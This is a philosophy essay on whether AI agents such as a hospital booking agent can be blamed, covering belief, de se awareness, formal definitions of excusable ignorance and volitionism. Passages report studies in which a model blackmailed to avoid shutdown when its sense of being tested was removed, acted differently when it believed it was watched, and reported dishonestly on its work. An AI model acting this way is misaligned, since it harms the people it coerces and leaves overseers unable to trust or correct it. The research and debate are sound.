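Their argument about awareness begins with belief. To believe that a patient has gone home is to take it to be true. They hold that this involves only being able to draw inferences from it, being disposed to report it sincerely, and letting it guide one's actions. The booking agent in case A does roughly this when it infers from the record that nobody needs the ride, gives the discharge as its reason, and cancels. A critic should question the word "sincerely". A sincere report expresses what the speaker believes, so sincerity cannot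 show that a machine has beliefs unless we have some other way to tell such a report from an output that merely has the right form.

A belief also has to be about something. John Searle held that a computer's states are about things only in a borrowed sense, because people interpret them, and that genuine representation depends on consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller prefer theories that explain representation without relying on consciousness. On Nicholas Shea's theory, an internal state represents a thing if it reliably corresponds to that thing and the system uses the correspondence to do a job that some process has shaped the system to do. Evolution and learning from feedback are both such processes, so a trained system can have representations of the same general kind as an animal's.

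Ned Block distinguished two things that people call consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with a toothache. It is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for controlling action. Neil Levy's 2014 account holds that responsibility requires something close to access consciousness, which he calls *personal availability*. Information is personally available to an agent if she can easily retrieve it for use in reasoning and it is "online", meaning that it is helping to guide what she does. Information about the traffic lights is personally available to a driver who gets home safely while thinking about something else. Information about the allergy is not personally available to the babysitter who forgets it, because it isn't helping to guide what she does.

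In case A, the patient's dialysis schedule may sit in a database that the agent could search in a second. It still isn't personally available, because the agent never consults it and it plays no part in the cancellation. The discharge entry is personally available. Neither point depends on whether the agent feels anything. (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also cite a survey in which people credited God with full agency but no experience, and frogs with experience but no agency. That is evidence of how people think about minds, and only weak evidence of what responsibility requires.)

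They think three of the four things an agent must be aware of pose no difficulty, namely consequences, alternatives and moral valence. Trading programs already predict the results of buying or selling. To represent an act as wrong, they say, a system needs only a function that takes acts and circumstances and returns verdicts, and it can adjust that function in response to feedback.

The claim about verdicts is too quick, since a spam filter has a function of that sort and no concept of wrongness. They consider the objection that a machine might pick out impermissible acts without understanding what is wrong with them. They reply by drawing on Michael McKenna, who compares what a person's conduct conveys to what a speaker's words mean. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation, so perhaps such a system could take part in a moral one. But a person can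 talk fluently about cruelty without seeing what is bad about it. If awareness *de re* is enough for blame, the agent in case B would not need to understand what is wrong with its act. It would need only to represent that the patient will miss dialysis.

### Marta and the two robots

A person can be unaware of the act itself. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined asking someone why she was ringing a bell and getting the answer "Good heavens! I didn't know I was ringing it". The person isn't ringing the bell intentionally, because she isn't aware that she is the one ringing it.

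Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller show how specific this awareness is with the story of Marta. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the authorities distribute a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. Marta, who believes that infected people should stay at home, takes it and looks in the mirror, but a sudden change in the light hides the new colour. She sets off for the cinema, and a neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she can believe what she hears without forming the belief "I am going out infected". Philosophers call awareness of this first-person kind *de se* ("of oneself"), and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that without it Marta is not responsible for going out infected.

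More information about Marta would not help. To show this, they adapt an example from David Lewis. C3PO and R2D2 share an environment, where C3PO names aloud whatever happens and R2D2 only beeps. Each knows every fact about the place that could be written in a book, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. Neither can work out from these facts which robot it is. Giving each robot a serial number does not help, because it would still have to know that the number is its own.

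Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller grant that a human with C3PO's knowledge would easily know who she was, and that her conscious experience would put her in a position to know it. They don't conclude that experience is necessary. Manuel García-Carpintero, Christopher Peacocke and François Recanati, however, explain *de se* awareness through experience. If they are right, nobody can tell whether a machine could be responsible until we know what consciousness requires. Sebastián has traced the basic form of *de se* awareness to self-maintenance, the way living things keep up the conditions of their own survival, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not do that. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that *de se* representation is a special kind of representation. If so, according to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, our reluctance to hold machines responsible is probably unjustified.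 Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's conclusion therefore depends on a theory that nobody has yet supplied.

We can make some progress without the theory by asking what difference Marta's "I" makes. She keeps walking until she recognises herself in the shout, and then, given what she believes, she goes home. Suppose that a hospital's booking agents share a log, and agent 14 reads there that agent 14 has cancelled the ride of a patient who is still in treatment. If it treats this as one more error by some agent, it is like Marta before she recognises herself. If it restores the booking and checks its other cancellations, the information plays the same role for it as "I" does for Marta. Those who tie *de se* awareness to experience will reply that the agent only behaves as if it had recognised itself. They would then need to explain why lacking an experience should excuse it from blame, when its information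 guides it exactly as Marta's guides her.

### Whether responsibility requires experience

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Carissa Véliz (2021) calls algorithms "moral zombies" and holds that, because they lack sentience, they can neither respond to reasons nor be autonomous. Raffaele Rodogno thinks that we cannot master the concept of wrongness without moral emotions. Semler, in the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that moral agency does not require experience. Semler takes the abilities that moral agency requires and looks for instances of each that involve no experience.

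People often drive without being aware of every press of the brake. A traveller packs her passport because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief. Rodogno compares a person without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she misses how colours connect with moods. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red, if not all of it, and can learn that blue makes people feel calm.

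It is hard to extend these examples to a being that has no experience at all. Semler says that once we have found beliefs and desires that involve no experience, we can imagine an entity that has only those. But the traveller is a conscious person, and perhaps her belief counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind. A functionalist says that the belief's causal role makes it a belief, and that a machine's state could play the same role. Himma would disagree, and examples taken from conscious people cannot settle the dispute.

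In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) defends a different argument, the "epistemic challenge". It holds that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. One reply is that we do know other people are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check, as people could recognise gold long before they knew anything about atoms. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness really is uncertain. This answers the first reply better than the second. It also creates a new problem, since people have no settled practice of holding non-humans responsible.

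Neither Semler nor Gudmunsen thinks existing machines are moral agents. Semler holds that these systems lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. Gudmunsen accepts that many of them have intentional states, but thinks none is both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons at the same time.

### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a different argument against holding language models responsible. He argues that only agents whose acts express commitments can be morally responsible, because only they can justify or repudiate what they did. Such an agent must have *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and it must be able to take its acts as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to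 us. If the booking agent is like the thermometer, it is exempt from responsibility, and there is no ignorance in case A because the agent never believed anything false.

Keshet supports this by describing how the models work. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of one, and a sampling procedure then picks a token. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, but Keshet argues that this randomness isn't choice, and that a reasoning system isn't deliberating when it generates several answers and keeps the most frequent. A model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, and it has no capacity to reconcile the two.

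Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but functionalists look for choice in the processing that makes one answer much more probable than another, not in the sampling. He replies that functional equivalence in inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good objection to behaviourism, but functionalism is about the causal roles of inner states, which inputs and outputs alone do not reveal. He also describes training as predicting the next token of existing text, without any sampling, which leaves out reinforcement learning on the model's own sampled outputs. On Shea's theory, feedback of that kind can give inner states their content.

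Keshet's most interesting claim is that a model's output involves no self-reference and that the model has no perspective from which to endorse or disown that output. This is partly a claim about what happens inside the model, which researchers can investigate.

### What a language model has available

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of this kind, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues looked inside Claude models for information that works as accessible thoughts do in people. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over a thousand prompts, most increases the model's tendency to produce that token now or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The researchers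 call this part of the activity the J-space, after the Jacobian matrix they use to find it. They take no position on whether it involves experience.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. When researchers replaced the J-space pattern for Spanish with the one for French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks require information about the language, but only naming the language and naming an author depended on the J-space.

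A second experiment used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But the basic swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials when the researchers tried to substitute one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. Anthropic says in its plain-language summary that a model with its J-space blocked still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

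This is good evidence of the availability that Levy describes, because the model can use a piece of information in many kinds of reasoning, and changing the information changes the conclusion. In 2021 Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller had to argue from general theories of representation that a machine could do this. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. His replication is part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

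One result is a borderline case for Levy. Models can break lines of text at about the right width, but no number words appear in the J-space while they do it. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared there, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. So the count guides the line breaks, but it becomes available for reasoning only when a question needs it. Levy requires only that the agent can easily retrieve the information, so this may meet his requirement.

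The information in the J-space can also bear on how a model ought to act. In one test of Sonnet 4.5, an AI assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these and related patterns, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, but whether it took the situation to be real affected what it did. Whether a situation is real is the kind of particular fact that Aristotle thought a person could be excusably wrong about.

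In another experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles. Nobody interrupted it in the tests. One test used 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. After the training, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 patterns for ethical words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. So patterns connected with honesty were influencing the trained model's conduct. This is more than a function that returns verdicts, but less than a belief that a particular act is wrong, because an active pattern for "honest" is not yet a judgment about anything.

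### Reports on inner states

Checking whether a machine's reports about itself depend on the states they describe is at least part of a test for sincerity. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for such reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). His method, *concept injection*, adds the pattern for a concept to a model's activity and checks whether the model reports it. He counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and would change if the state changed. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and the report must come from a representation of the state, not just from an impulse to say the injected word. Lindsey found that models can report their states accurately, but not consistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used the same criteria and kept the visible text fixed while changing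 hidden states. It identified internal components that influence whether a model reports interference and where it says the interference occurred.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds it mixed. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it had information about itself that its behaviour alone would not reveal. But Song and colleagues (2025) found that models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities they assigned to those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models also follow hints planted in a prompt but acknowledge them in only a minority of their written reasoning. People are not always better. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found that participants confidently explained their choices with reasons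 that had demonstrably not caused them.

Some of the favourable results may show less than they seem to. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a model trained to describe its own internal activity has an advantage over other models because it works in its own representational format, while they have to translate. That is a fair objection to claims of a special faculty of introspection, but it matters less for responsibility, because Levy requires information to be available, whichever faculty makes it so. A false account of one's reasons also doesn't amount to ignorance of one's act. A man who deceives himself about why he sacked a colleague still knows that he sacked him. But models' failures to report their reasons accurately do make their written reasoning doubtful evidence of what they believed, and this was the main evidence in Anthropic's account of the three hacking incidents.

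### Whose act it is

Few of these experiments bear on awareness of an act as one's own. In the closest one, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the opening of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the pattern for "BUT" became strongly active. The pattern was much weaker when they made the model attribute to someone else a preference that person obviously wouldn't hold, such as a cost-of-living campaigner wanting higher food prices. It was also much weaker in the base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant. The signal therefore seems to distinguish the model's own preferences from other people's.

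The model still argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases and never argued for its own. When the imposed statement was a factual error or the campaigner's wrong preference, it defended the statement only 3% of the time. Keshet could fairly say that an agent with commitments would have objected. The signal can also be explained without *de se* awareness. Training has taught the model in detail what a character called Claude would say, so it may detect a departure from that character without representing the character as itself, just as C3PO could know everything about C3PO without knowing that he is C3PO.

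Another comparison with the base model counts somewhat against this explanation. When a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the patterns for "dangerous" and "WARNING" are active in the trained model while it is still processing the user's sentence, whereas the base model's active patterns at that point are for words like "pain" and "now". After training, the assistant's reactions affect how the model processes what other people write, which makes the assistant more than one character among many. A functionalist could see this as the start of a first-person point of view.

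There is weaker evidence that the trained model keeps track of its own failures. Gurnee and colleagues told models not to think about something while copying out a sentence. The forbidden concept still appeared in the J-space, and so did "damn", in 82% of trials with the trained model and 30% with the base model. They interpret this as self-appraisal, but call that interpretation speculative because they have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, produced the word.

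Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the study, see clear signs that information is globally available in Claude but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. In their commentary, they say Claude probably has no sense of a continuous self, since it has no body and a conversation does not change its long-term connections. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models so far from research on their internal mechanisms, but they remain very uncertain whether such models have any experience. Anyone who explains *de se* awareness by experience must be just as uncertain whether a model can be aware of its acts as its own.

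The lack of continuity matters less than it may seem because, as Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out, an agent can be responsible for what it does at a given moment even if it ceases to exist immediately afterwards. But a booking agent that keeps nothing from one session to the next cannot remember the cancellation when it reads about it in the log. It has to work out from its instructions that it is agent 14, and the case of the two robots suggests that a name alone is not enough for this.

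## Two formal definitions of the knowledge requirement

Even if the booking agent has beliefs of some kind, we need to know which beliefs count and how strong they must be to decide whether its ignorance excuses it. Philosophers mostly argue about this using examples. A few researchers have defined the knowledge requirement in logic or probability theory, so that anyone can work out what it implies for a given case.

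### Excusable ignorance as a fact about possible worlds

Kubyshkina and colleagues aim to capture what Peels's two fully excusing states, disbelieving and deep ignorance, have in common. They observe that in both states the person doesn't regard the proposition as true in any scenario she considers.

They make this exact with possible worlds. A world is a description of how things might be, and it is *accessible* to an agent if the agent regards what it contains as possibly true. If *p* stands for some proposition and *Ip* is short for "the agent is excusably ignorant that *p*", the definition is:

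> *Ip* holds if and only if *p* is true in the actual world and is not true in any other world accessible to the agent.

The first half is there because nobody can be ignorant of something false. The word "other" excludes the actual world from consideration, since people reason from their guesses about the world, not from the world itself.

In the logic Kubyshkina and Petrolo published in 2021, every proposition was either true or false in every world. If *p* was not true in an accessible world, it was false there, so an agent could be excusably ignorant of *p* only by believing the opposite. That leaves out anyone to whom *p* has never occurred. Their example is someone who has never heard of the novel *Midnight's Children* but is wondering whether Kashmir is in India. She considers worlds where it is and worlds where it isn't. With only two values, "Salman Rushdie wrote *Midnight's Children*"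 would also have to be true or false in each of those worlds, though she has no view on it. So they later added a third value, "neither true nor false", for propositions the agent is not considering.

In case A, let *p* be "the patient is still having dialysis", which is true. The agent might be in any of three states:

- It believes the record, so *p* is false in every accessible world. *Ip* holds, and the agent has a full excuse.
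- It cancels rides from a list and the question of who is still in treatment never arises. *p* has the third value in every accessible world, so *Ip* holds again.
- It thinks that the record is probably right but might be wrong. *p* is true in at least one accessible world, so *Ip* fails and the full excuse is gone.

Even one such world, however far-fetched, removes the excuse. An agent that bears in mind that each patient's record could be wrong would therefore never have the excuse. The logic cannot express how likely a world is, and it has no partial excuses, which Kubyshkina and colleagues deliberately set aside.

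### How a message ends the excuse

Now suppose that before the agent acts, a nurse tells it that the patient is still in treatment. Logicians usually model such an announcement by deleting every world in which it isn't true. In case A this leaves only the actual world. Since there are no other worlds, *p* is true in none of them, so the agent absurdly still counts as excusably ignorant of what the nurse has just told it, and becomes excusably ignorant of every other truth as well.

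Kubyshkina and colleagues therefore add a world instead of deleting any. In the new world, the message is true, along with whatever follows from it and every truth of which the agent was not already ignorant. The agent now has an accessible world in which *p* is true, so it is no longer excused. Because its old worlds remain, the agent need not believe the nurse to lose its excuse; she only has to raise the possibility.

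Under this rule, however, an agent that loses an excuse can never get it back. Suppose the agent rings the ward to check, and a clerk wrongly assures it that the man has gone home. A human who then cancelled the ride would have a very good excuse, but the world that the nurse added is still accessible, so *Ip* still fails. The rule gives a better result for Claude Mythos 5, which recognised during a hacking exercise that it might be on the real internet and then argued itself out of the idea. Its excuse ended when it saw the possibility, and its bad argument could not restore it. The logic has no way to distinguish a good reason for dropping a possibility from a bad one.

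The absurdity about deleted worlds also points to a gap in the definition, which doesn't require an agent to have any accessible worlds. A thermostat considers no possibilities, so by the definition it is excusably ignorant of every truth, when it should instead be exempt. Kubyshkina and colleagues assume that the agent can be blamed. That is reasonable for a father with a bar of chocolate, but whether a machine can be blamed is part of what needs to be settled.

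### Beckers's definition

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, wanted a definition that people could apply to the decisions of AI systems and that the systems could also use to make their own decisions. He assumes that the control condition is met, because he counts any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control. He defines responsibility for a particular outcome, which he treats as weaker than blame or praise and as a precondition of both.

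He uses causal models, which are sets of variables together with equations that fix the values of some from the values of others. The variables in Case A are whether the agent cancels, whether the car comes, whether the patient is still in treatment, and whether he misses dialysis. The car comes unless the agent cancels. The patient misses dialysis if he is in treatment and the car doesn't come. To find out what would have happened if the agent hadn't cancelled, we set "cancels" to "no" and work through the equations again.

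Beckers's causal condition builds on the legal scholar Richard Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. The patient being in treatment and the car not coming are together sufficient for a missed dialysis, and neither is sufficient alone, so each is a cause. The cancellation caused the car not to come and so, through a chain, caused the missed dialysis. Beckers adds a counterfactual test: there must be some alternative action that would not have caused the outcome along the same path or any part of it. Keeping the ride is such an action, since the patient would then have had his dialysis.

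The epistemic condition concerns the agent's own probabilities just before it acts, spread over the causal models and circumstances that it thinks possible. Beckers requires that the agent had some alternative action of which, by those probabilities, at least one of the following was true:

1. It would have made the outcome less likely.
2. It would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent caused it.

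If the agent in case A is certain that the patient has gone home, it assigns a probability of 0 to a missed dialysis whether it cancels or not, so it is not responsible. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that the record is wrong, cancelling raises the probability from 0 to 0.02, and it is responsible. Any chance of error above zero would make it responsible, so Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. This is the rise in the probability of the outcome plus α times the rise in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight that he leaves open. The agent's degree of responsibility is then 0.02 + 0.02α. With a 50% chance of error it would be 0.5 + 0.5α, and for the agent in case B, which knows that the patient will miss dialysis, it is 1 + α, the maximum.

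This definition handles the clerk's false assurance better than the logic does, because the agent's probability can fall again after the call. It deals less well with an agent who never thinks of the question. Beckers assumes for simplicity that all the models in an agent's head use the same variables, so he can represent a possibility the agent never thought of only by giving it probability zero, as if the agent had considered it and ruled it out.

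### The rival definitions

Beckers's two clauses come from two earlier accounts. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They use game theory and, in Beckers's reconstruction, ask whether the agent could have made it less likely that she *caused* the outcome. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use causal models and ask whether the agent could have made the outcome itself less likely.

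An act can raise the chance of an outcome while lowering the agent's chance of being one of its causes. Beckers imagines a bomb wired to two switches, either of which will set it off. An assassin at the second switch thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on the first. Turning on his own switch makes the explosion certain. But one of the detonators works only if the first switch is on and the second is off, so if the assassin leaves his switch off and his colleague turns on the first, leaving it off is one of the causes of the explosion. By turning his switch on, he lowers his chance of being a cause from 0.6 to 0.4. The condition that Beckers attributes to Braham and van Hees therefore implies that he is not responsible for the explosion, though he plainly is.

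Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test gives the wrong result for a firing squad. If each of ten marksmen is certain the others will shoot, none of them thinks his own shot affects the probability of the prisoner's death, so by this test nobody is responsible. Beckers's second clause is meant to prevent this, because each marksman could have avoided being a cause of the death without making it any likelier. The same would apply to two booking agents that can each cancel a patient's ride, if each knows the patient needs it and is certain the other will cancel.

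Case A raises separate problems for Braham and van Hees. They assume everyone knows the options and the outcome of each combination of choices, so people are ignorant only of what others will do. But the booking agent is mistaken about the patient. Beckers also points out that their games leave no room for intermediate steps. In Case A, the cancellation leads to the missed dialysis only through such a step, the car not coming, so it would not count as a cause.

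Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the cost of the alternatives, which is one advantage they have over Beckers. They multiply the difference in probability by (*N* − *d*)/*N*, where *d* is the extra cost of the alternative and *N* is a number, larger than any of the costs, that whoever is judging picks to set how much cost matters. Suppose *N* is 100, keeping an unneeded ride costs 40, and cancelling costs nothing. If an agent cancels with a 2% doubt, its degree of blameworthiness compared with keeping the ride is 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012. Now suppose the agent could also ring the ward, at a cost of 5, and the ward always knows the answer. Compared with ringing, the degree is 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.019. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the highest figure over all the alternatives, so an agent with a low-cost way to check is more to blame than one without. That seems right, and Beckers's degree of responsibility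 would be the same for both agents.

### What the agent should have thought of

Both the logic and Beckers's definition describe the agent only as it is when it acts. They therefore give the same verdict on a booking agent that a ward clerk misled, one that once wrote itself a note never to check discharge records, and one that could have looked up the patient's schedule in a second but didn't. Worse, a system has more excuses the fewer possibilities it considers. Beckers suggests that designers could require an AI system to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. If responsibility is judged by its own probabilities, the system might learn to meet this requirement by becoming overconfident.

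Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw this problem. A man who drives after several beers may sincerely think that an accident is unlikely. A doctor may sincerely believe that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read its warnings. In such cases they would replace the agent's own probabilities with those it should have had, which for the doctor are the ones he would have had after reading the literature. Suppose the agent in case A, after reading the schedule, would have put the chance that the patient still needed his ride at 0.9. Leaving costs aside, its blameworthiness then rises from 0 to 0.9.

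But they don't define which probabilities an agent should have had. They let whoever applies the definition choose the probabilities that seem most appropriate, which leaves that person to settle the hardest part of the epistemic condition. In a 2019 conference talk, *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, Beckers set aside cases like the doctor's and left "reasonable" models of the agent to future work. His 2023 definition still uses the agent's own probabilities.

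Neither approach settles whether the agent must know that the outcome is bad. Beckers leaves the value of outcomes to a later theory of blame, so the agent in case B is responsible for the missed dialysis to the maximum degree, and an agent that knowingly gets a patient to his treatment on time is equally responsible for that. In the logic, *p* can be any proposition, including "it is wrong to cancel this ride". The agent in case B doesn't regard that as true in any accessible world, so it is excusably ignorant of it. Kubyshkina and colleagues adopted Peels's list of relevant propositions, which includes the agent's own obligations, and so they treat moral ignorance as an excuse without arguing for it. The two results don't strictly conflict, since responsibility in Beckers's sense doesn't amount to blame. But anyone who extended his definition to blame would have to decide, without help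 from the formalism, whether the agent's moral ignorance matters.

### Finding a language model's worlds and probabilities

To apply either definition to a real system, we would have to know which worlds it regards as possible or what probabilities it assigns. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, not for the state of a patient. We could ask it whether this patient is still in treatment and treat the probability of "yes" as its degree of belief. But that probability might change with the wording, and asking may change the belief we are trying to measure. In the logic, a question can have the same effect as an announcement, because it raises a possibility that the agent may not have considered. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 2% when asked may not have taken that possibility into account at all when it cancelled the ride.

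Researchers could avoid this by looking inside the model at the moment of the decision, as Anthropic's experiments on accessible information do. If they found a representation of the patient as still in treatment, and strengthening it made the model keep the ride, they would have a fair case that the model regarded this as possible. Finding nothing would be harder to interpret, because the model might believe that the patient is not in treatment, or might never have considered the question.

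A third method is to infer the probabilities from choices, as decision theorists infer a person's beliefs from the bets she will take. We could tell the agent that a missed dialysis is ten times as bad as making the journey, then twenty times, and so on until it keeps the ride. If it switches at fifty, it seems to put the chance that the patient needs the ride at about 2%. But an agent that was certain he needed it, and gave his health a fiftieth of the weight we told it to, would switch at the same point. So if the agent in case A had a slight doubt, it could look just like the agent in case B in these tests, although the first doesn't know about the harm and the second doesn't care.

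If we rerun both agents with a corrected discharge record, the agent in case A keeps the ride, but the agent in case B still cancels it.

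## The view that only knowing wrongdoers can be blamed

Neither formal definition can settle whether the agent's ignorance in case A was its own fault. Michael Zimmerman (1997) and Gideon Rosen (2004) asked what would have to be true of a person's past for her ignorance to be her fault. They concluded that at some point she must have done something while believing that it was wrong. Philosophers call this view *volitionism*. Zimmerman still defends it in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2022), and Philip Robichaud (2025) notes in a review of the book that Zimmerman calls the view "pretty radical".

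On 3 May 1945 Sir Arthur Coningham, a British air commander, ordered an attack on three German ships in the Bay of Lübeck. He did not know that the Germans had put about 10,000 concentration camp survivors on board, and an estimated 7,800 of them died. *Tracing Culpable Ignorance* (Peels 2011) asks whether Coningham was to blame. That seems to depend on whether he should have found out. Suppose that he should have, and that he failed to investigate carefully enough. Presumably he thought he needed no more evidence. But then he was ignorant of his duty to investigate, and we have to ask whether that ignorance was his fault too.

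Stated in general terms, with "ignorant" meaning that a person has no true belief in mind that her act is wrong, the argument runs:

1. Whoever does wrong either believes at the time that the act is wrong, all things considered, or is ignorant that it is.
2. If she is ignorant, she is blameworthy for the act only if she is blameworthy for her ignorance.
3. She is blameworthy for her ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act or omission for which she is blameworthy.
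4. Premises 1 to 3 apply to that earlier act or omission as well.
5. Nobody has an endless series of blameworthy acts behind her.
6. So anyone who is blameworthy for a wrong act either did it believing that it was wrong, or did it because of something else that she did believing that to be wrong.

Philosophers call this conclusion the akrasia requirement, after *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own judgment of what one ought to do. *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness* quotes Rosen's version: "our first sin must be a knowing sin".

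Premise 3 rests on the claim that people cannot believe things at will. Coningham could decide to send out another reconnaissance plane, but he could not decide to believe that there were prisoners on the ships. If he is to blame for what he believed, it must be because of something he did or failed to do that led him to believe it. Smith (1983) called such an earlier act a *benighting act*. She also set out three positions on ignorance that is a person's own fault, which may be no excuse, a partial excuse or a full excuse for what the person does because of it. The regress argument holds on all three. If such ignorance is a full excuse, people are never to blame for acts done from ignorance and can be blamed only for the benighting act.

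A benighting act also has to be wrong, which depends on whether the person had a duty to find something out, not on how easy it would have been. Rosen describes Ed, who wanders onto private land with no signs on it. Ed could have checked the property records at the municipal office before his walk, but nobody has a duty to do that. Even if somebody had slipped a map of the boundaries into his backpack, so that he only had to open it, he would do nothing wrong by not looking, because he would have no reason to think it was there.

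Neil Levy reaches the same conclusion by appealing to fairness. He argues that we may blame someone only if we could reasonably have expected her to act otherwise, and that we can reasonably expect only what she could have done by reasoning rather than by luck. She can reason only from the reasons she thinks she has. Someone who sees no need to check doesn't think she has a reason to, so we cannot reasonably expect her to check.

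This version seems to me the more vulnerable one. A person's reasons may depend on what is in her mind without depending on how she judges it. Suppose Coningham had read two reports of prisoners on the ships and dismissed them as insignificant. His beliefs would still have given him a reason to investigate. Levy would say that he could no longer have reached the right decision by reasoning, but people do sometimes reconsider evidence they have dismissed, and it isn't only luck when they do.

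### Why almost everybody would go free

People rarely think "this is wrong" while doing wrong. A man who lies to get out of a dinner is usually thinking about the dinner. If volitionists are right that only a conscious belief counts, he lied in ignorance, and we could blame him only if he had earlier knowingly done something that left him ignorant. Levy cites psychological research to show that people rarely do this.

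Even someone who knows she is acting wrongly may be excused. Rosen imagines Bonnie, who elbows aside a parent waiting in the rain with two children and takes their taxi. A week later she calmly explains that she knew she had no right to it, but was in a hurry and didn't much care about them or about doing what was right. Most of us would be angrier after hearing this. Rosen suggests that Bonnie is ignorant as well. She thinks the rights and welfare of others matter little, when in fact they matter a great deal, so she doesn't know what she had most reason to do. On this account, selfish people are excused if they sincerely believe that other people's interests matter little.

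Other wrongdoers lose their belief that an act is wrong before they do it. Eric Poehlman, who falsified data at the University of Vermont, told a court that altering the data had come to seem the right thing to do, because people in his laboratory depended on him for their salaries. FitzPatrick's *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) uses him to illustrate what Rosen calls ordinary weakness of will. Unlike a truly akratic person, who acts while still judging that she shouldn't, an ordinarily weak-willed person loses confidence in that judgment. He persuades himself that what he wants to do is at least as reasonable, so by the time he acts, he is ignorant that it is wrong.

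The two are so hard to tell apart, even in one's own case, that Rosen concludes we are never entitled to be confident that anyone is to blame for a bad act. Zimmerman and Levy conclude instead that blameworthy people are rare.

I think FitzPatrick is right to reject Rosen's scepticism. He often knows, while eating a large bowl of ice cream, that he shouldn't be eating it. People also feel guilt or shame during an act, which would make little sense if they thought they were acting well. These feelings can mislead, since upbringing can make someone ashamed of things she doesn't think wrong, and a person who believes that all her options are wrong may feel guilty whichever she takes. But they are often good enough evidence. FitzPatrick doesn't think this defeats the argument, because many of the people we most want to blame never saw that they were doing wrong, at the time or earlier.

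Peels has two further objections about how rare akrasia is. One is statistical. If 95% of blameworthy acts result from an earlier blameworthy act, the chance of finding two such earlier acts in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and it keeps falling as the chain gets longer. After fourteen steps it is below a half, so the chain has probably reached an akratic act by then. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to the pasts of blameworthy people. Volitionists already hold that those pasts contain akrasia. They deny that many people have such a past, and the calculation has no bearing on that.

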